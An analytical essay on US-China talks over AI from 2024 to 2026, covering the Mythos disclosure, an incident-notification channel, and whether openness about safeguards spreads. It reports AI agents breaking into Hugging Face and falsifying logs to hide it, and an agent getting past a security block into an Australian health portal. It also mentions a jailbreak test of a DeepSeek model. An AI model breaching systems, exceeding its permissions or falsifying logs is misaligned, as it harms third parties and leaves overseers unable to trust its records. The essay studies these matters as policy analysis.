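In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution asked governments for their views but committed them to very little. The United Nations advisory board, whose members include experts from Washington, Moscow and Beijing, expects transparency measures for new technologies to remain voluntary for now. It suggests that states could notify one another of incidents and agree on common testing standards.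 It also warns of a two-tier system, because many governments lack the technical staff to carry out such measures.

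## Disclosure about advanced AI and the talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, much as the United Nations advisory board had suggested. Two years earlier, Chinese officials had dismissed American warnings that AI might escape human control. In between, American companies had announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. They had also admitted that some of their AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into other organisations' computers. This openness may have led China to cooperate, but both governments were also trying to preserve a trade truce, and most of the disclosures had come from companies rather than states.

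### Warnings without an accident

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Xi already seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026.

The talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Chinese scholar Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, describes the Geneva talks more favorably, as "a cautious but meaningful step". The Americans could not point to a serious accident,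 and Chinese delegates who already suspected a trap had little reason to accept their warnings.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement about AI in Peru that November. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower wording, a government could still use AI to analyse the warnings on which a president would act. Neither side gave up a weapon or opened a site to inspectors, and outsiders cannot check whether either has kept the agreement.

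Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

### The model that alarmed both capitals

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The company released it only to selected partners so they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month with the model's help than in the whole of 2025. The essay also quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other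 side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

This was mainly a capability disclosure, although rivals also learned something about Anthropic's safeguards from the restricted release. The company gave up some sales and gained publicity. It did not publish the model, but it showed competitors that such a model was possible.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". But the two governments may have feared different things. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Some had said they might never catch their American competitors. That is a fear of falling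 behind rather than of losing control of AI, and it could make a government race harder.

Trump and Xi agreed during the visit, on 13–15 May, to open an official AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, reports that he also spoke of keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists. Two governments can share that aim without trusting each other. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

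### Four incidents

In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They then tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI later explained the incident in detail, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted report would be.

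Another OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data in June when it hit a security block. It found a way into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server, according to CCTV News. OpenAI apologised publicly only on 28 September, two days after China and the United States announced their agreement.

CCTV News also retold a CNN report of 19 September about a near miss involving the American armed forces, which the Pentagon had not disclosed itself. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and an American patrol crew was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that AI had helped produce the intelligence report.

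The last of the four cases concerned Chinese companies. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had found campaigns by seven Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, allegedly sent its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It also attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Beijing has rejected American claims about distillation.

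Some of the relayed questions contained sensitive information. Bessent later said the leak of Chinese data through Kimi was one reason Beijing had taken AI more seriously. He told Brown (2026) that Chinese leaders "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

His explanation does not fit the incident well. According to Anthropic, Moonshot chose to send its customers' questions abroad, which is not evidence of how powerful Kimi is. Beijing might more naturally have concluded that Chinese companies depended on an American model and were leaking secrets to it. That would be a reason to control them more tightly and to build better Chinese models, with or without talks.

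### What the governments agreed

Bessent presented the American proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Under it, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent told reporters afterwards that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans refused to discuss chip controls, which the Chinese delegates in Geneva had repeatedly raised. China continued the talks anyway, which suggests that it wanted something from them besides access to chips.

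Six days later the two governments announced the dialogue and the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements, which differ mainly in the name of the technology. The Chinese statement uses "AI", while the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but they don't describe how the channel will work.

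It is unclear whether the channel has begun to operate, or when. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said in the CCTV News report of 5 October that he understood it was already running. Two days earlier, Bessent had told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. On 10 November he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a safeguard disclosure by both governments, and more useful than another statement of concern.

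Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States imposed new limits on China's access to AI chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The meeting was friendly, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

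Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". China's official news agency reported a vaguer remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (both quoted in Rediff, 2026). The leaders released no written text of this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If both governments accepted Bessent's version, it would go further than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but China could later deny having accepted it.

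In the same city, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A bilateral channel is one of the few arrangements compatible with both positions, because it leaves each government free to build what it wants.

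In early December the two leaders were about to meet for the fourth time that year. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two countries' armed forces were still working on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents, and disagreement among American officials had slowed progress. Apparently, neither government had published any rules for the AI channel.

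### Whether disclosure caused the talks

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, before anyone had publicly reported the summer's incidents, so those incidents cannot have started it. The idea of an emergency line is also older than the incidents, since Xi favoured one in 2023 and American officials took the idea up again before the Beijing visit. At most, the incidents helped turn a general promise to talk into a channel specifically for incidents. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese think tank, does describe them as repeated alarm bells (Li [李], *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*).

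Mythos is a better candidate. The US administration had ignored AI talks for more than a year but became interested within weeks of the model's announcement, and its officials named the model as the reason. Chinese leaders also spoke differently from their delegates in Geneva. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection may be one-sided.

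But Trump had other reasons to go to Beijing. The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presents the results as a boost to the confidence of "businesses and consumers". Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI alongside tariffs and investment. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its controls on rare-earth exports were due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

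Military contacts grew as well. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and the two navies discussed unsafe encounters at sea later that month in Shanghai. Those meetings can be explained without any disclosure about AI. Relations between the two countries were improving in general, so some form of AI talks might have resumed even without Mythos.

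Both leaders also gained from looking cooperative. Trump's party had lost the midterm elections, including in farming states that hoped to sell more to China (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi wanted to stop further chip controls, and one economist told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option". An AI dialogue suits leaders in this position because it gives a summit a result without requiring either to concede anything.

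Trade probably brought the leaders together, and Mythos probably helped put AI on their agenda. Trade alone doesn't explain why the White House changed its mind about AI talks so quickly. The evidence about Beijing is much weaker because it comes mainly from American officials who wanted to claim progress and Chinese scholars who wanted the talks to succeed. A Chinese official's account of what the leadership thought before and after April would help settle the matter.

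If disclosure helped, it probably did so by revealing a shared danger. It can't have shown that the American government was peaceful, because a company made the disclosure for its own reasons. In the same essay, Anthropic cited Mythos as a reason for the United States to tighten its chip controls while it was ahead. Chinese readers therefore learned about a dangerous American capability from a company that wanted to keep China behind.

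They also had no open way to check Anthropic's claims. The company had shared Mythos only with selected partners, and it treated attempts by Chinese companies to access its ordinary models as fraud.

So far the disclosures have been followed by talks and an agreement in principle, but not by visible restraint. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued that the September dialogue should discuss slowing the race, but the two governments' announcements contain no such commitment. Trump said after the summit that he did not want to "integrate" American AI programmes with China's, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Beijing did not offer to slow down either. Li quotes the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that China would welcome new technology and fit good brakes before setting off.

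### Who should open up first

Some Chinese experts think American companies should take the lead in disclosing the risks of their AI. Liu Chong made this argument just after the Washington summit, according to the Korean journalist Choi (최) in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu heads a technology centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. He notes that many of the most advanced American models are closed, so outsiders cannot download and examine them, and thinks this is making other countries more worried.

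Liu wants governments, companies and researchers to agree on what their terms mean, but does not ask either country to share its core technology. They would have to decide how much independent action makes a system dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Agreeing on when to slow or stop would be a large step, since the two governments have not agreed to slow down at all. Liu also thinks AI is changing too fast for fixed red lines, and prefers responses that become stronger as the risk grows.

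Li, who works at the same think tank, does want red lines around the riskiest conduct, along with a system for reporting incidents. Li compares the competition to a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone speeds up as calls to slow down get louder, because nobody wants to pause alone. If that is right, American disclosure would persuade China to hold back only if China also had some assurance that it could catch an American company cheating.

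There is a good case for asking the leader to disclose first. American companies have the most advanced models, so they usually meet new dangers before anyone else, and in the historical cases strong states could disclose more safely than weak ones. But a detailed account of how a model failed might also help a competitor improve its own, and a think tank with links to an intelligence ministry may welcome that. More broadly, some American officials suspect that Beijing tends to stress that it is behind in order to win better terms, as in the talks on its entry to the World Trade Organization.

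Anthropic makes the opposite argument in *2028*. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. If American and Chinese developers are nearly level, it argues, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

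The race models give this argument some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is far enough ahead can take every precaution without losing. But the model leaves out how the laggard might respond, such as by stealing the technology, deploying a weapon early or attacking. Chinese delegates were already complaining in Geneva about the export controls meant to produce this lead, so a policy intended to make later talks easier may hinder talks in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, and recommend that it pursue safety both on its own and with China.

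Events in 2026 don't fully support either side. In May Anthropic wrote that the best American models were "at least several months ahead", and it treated a lead of 12 to 24 months as one the United States had yet to secure. Beijing agreed to a dialogue and a channel anyway, so modest cooperation apparently did not require the larger lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, might reply that cooperation was only modest because the lead is still small. He told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks, and that the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship can support.

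Self-interest also affects both arguments. Anthropic would benefit if the government weakened its Chinese competitors, and Chinese developers would benefit if American companies had to publish more.

### Whether safeguards spread

If openness about safeguards starts a race to the top, Chinese developers should become more open after American ones do. There are some signs of this on paper. The Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a framework that requires testing models for extreme risks before release. The Chinese standards committee TC260 has a special category for the most advanced systems, those trained with roughly 10²⁶ or more calculations. South Korean rules use about the same threshold, and a draft American law aims for a comparable one, according to GCSP.

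Similar rules don't prove that one country copied another. Researchers everywhere read the same papers, and Chinese regulators have their own reasons to fear that terrorists will use AI or that AI systems will become impossible to control. The two Chinese documents come from a research institute and a standards committee, and they don't show whether the companies that build the leading models follow them.

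Anthropic reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these developers, and its count may be out of date. In a test by an American government centre that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

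The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, now talk publicly about safety evaluation. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao (肖), 2026), a Chinese version of Xiao's article, treats this as a sign that the two countries are moving closer. Developers can talk about tests more easily than they can publish the results. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private instead of letting anyone download them. Private models are harder to misuse, but outsiders can no longer test them without permission.

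Two American companies provide a clearer example of one pledge leading to another. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

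OpenAI responded just as the theory of a race to the top predicts. But it also needed to restore confidence after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it may have wanted outside evaluators anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic share a government, investors and many customers, who could ask why one company had evaluators and the other did not. Few of them can ask a Chinese developer the same question, and no Chinese developer is known to have made the same promise.

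Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause training, because it did not want to stop while its competitors kept going. The two decisions are consistent, because evaluators may expose embarrassing facts but need not slow a company much, whereas a pause would give its rivals time to gain on it. Safeguards that don't slow companies down can therefore spread through example alone, but to adopt ones that do, each company would need to see its competitors slowing down too.

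### What the incident channel would require

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. California already requires such reports, and New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, but Bessent says the federal government's reviews of new models are still voluntary. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. Without prompt reports from companies, each government might learn of an incident from the press and have no further information to share.

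The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents count. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Which of the four incidents of 2026 would count depends heavily on which test the governments choose.

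| Incident | Unauthorised access by an agent in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | No, because Australia is a third country | Probably not |
| Moonshot sends customers' data to Claude | No, because the company did it on purpose | Unclear |
| Chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo | No | No, because an officer caught the mistake |

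The American proposal used a third test, whether an incident is serious enough to be a matter of national security. The ship case might qualify, since a mistaken boarding could have started a crisis, but the armed forces would then have to report their own near misses to a rival. Neither government has said that the channel covers military systems. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

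A useful notice would have to reveal which system was involved, what it did, whether it was still running and how to stop it. The United States might have to admit that a company had lost control of an undisclosed model, and describe a flaw that hackers could use before anyone had fixed it. China would run the same risks, and might also have to admit that one of its companies had let sensitive data leave the country, or that criminals were using a model Chinese developers had released for anyone to download. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect this information.

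The channel could be most valuable in the first hours after an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese power station. China would see an attack from American computers and might retaliate. A message through the channel would at least let each government know that the other was considering whether the shutdown was an accident. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, rivals recover from misunderstandings that both sides know about but not from those that only one side sees, which suggests that such a message would help.

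A government could abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident. The recipient would therefore want to see the agent's logs or hear from engineers who could explain how it escaped, and either would expose more of the system. In the Hugging Face case, though, the agents had tried to falsify the logs. Washington and Beijing have not said whether either may ask for such records, how quickly a notice must arrive, or what the recipient may do with what it learns.
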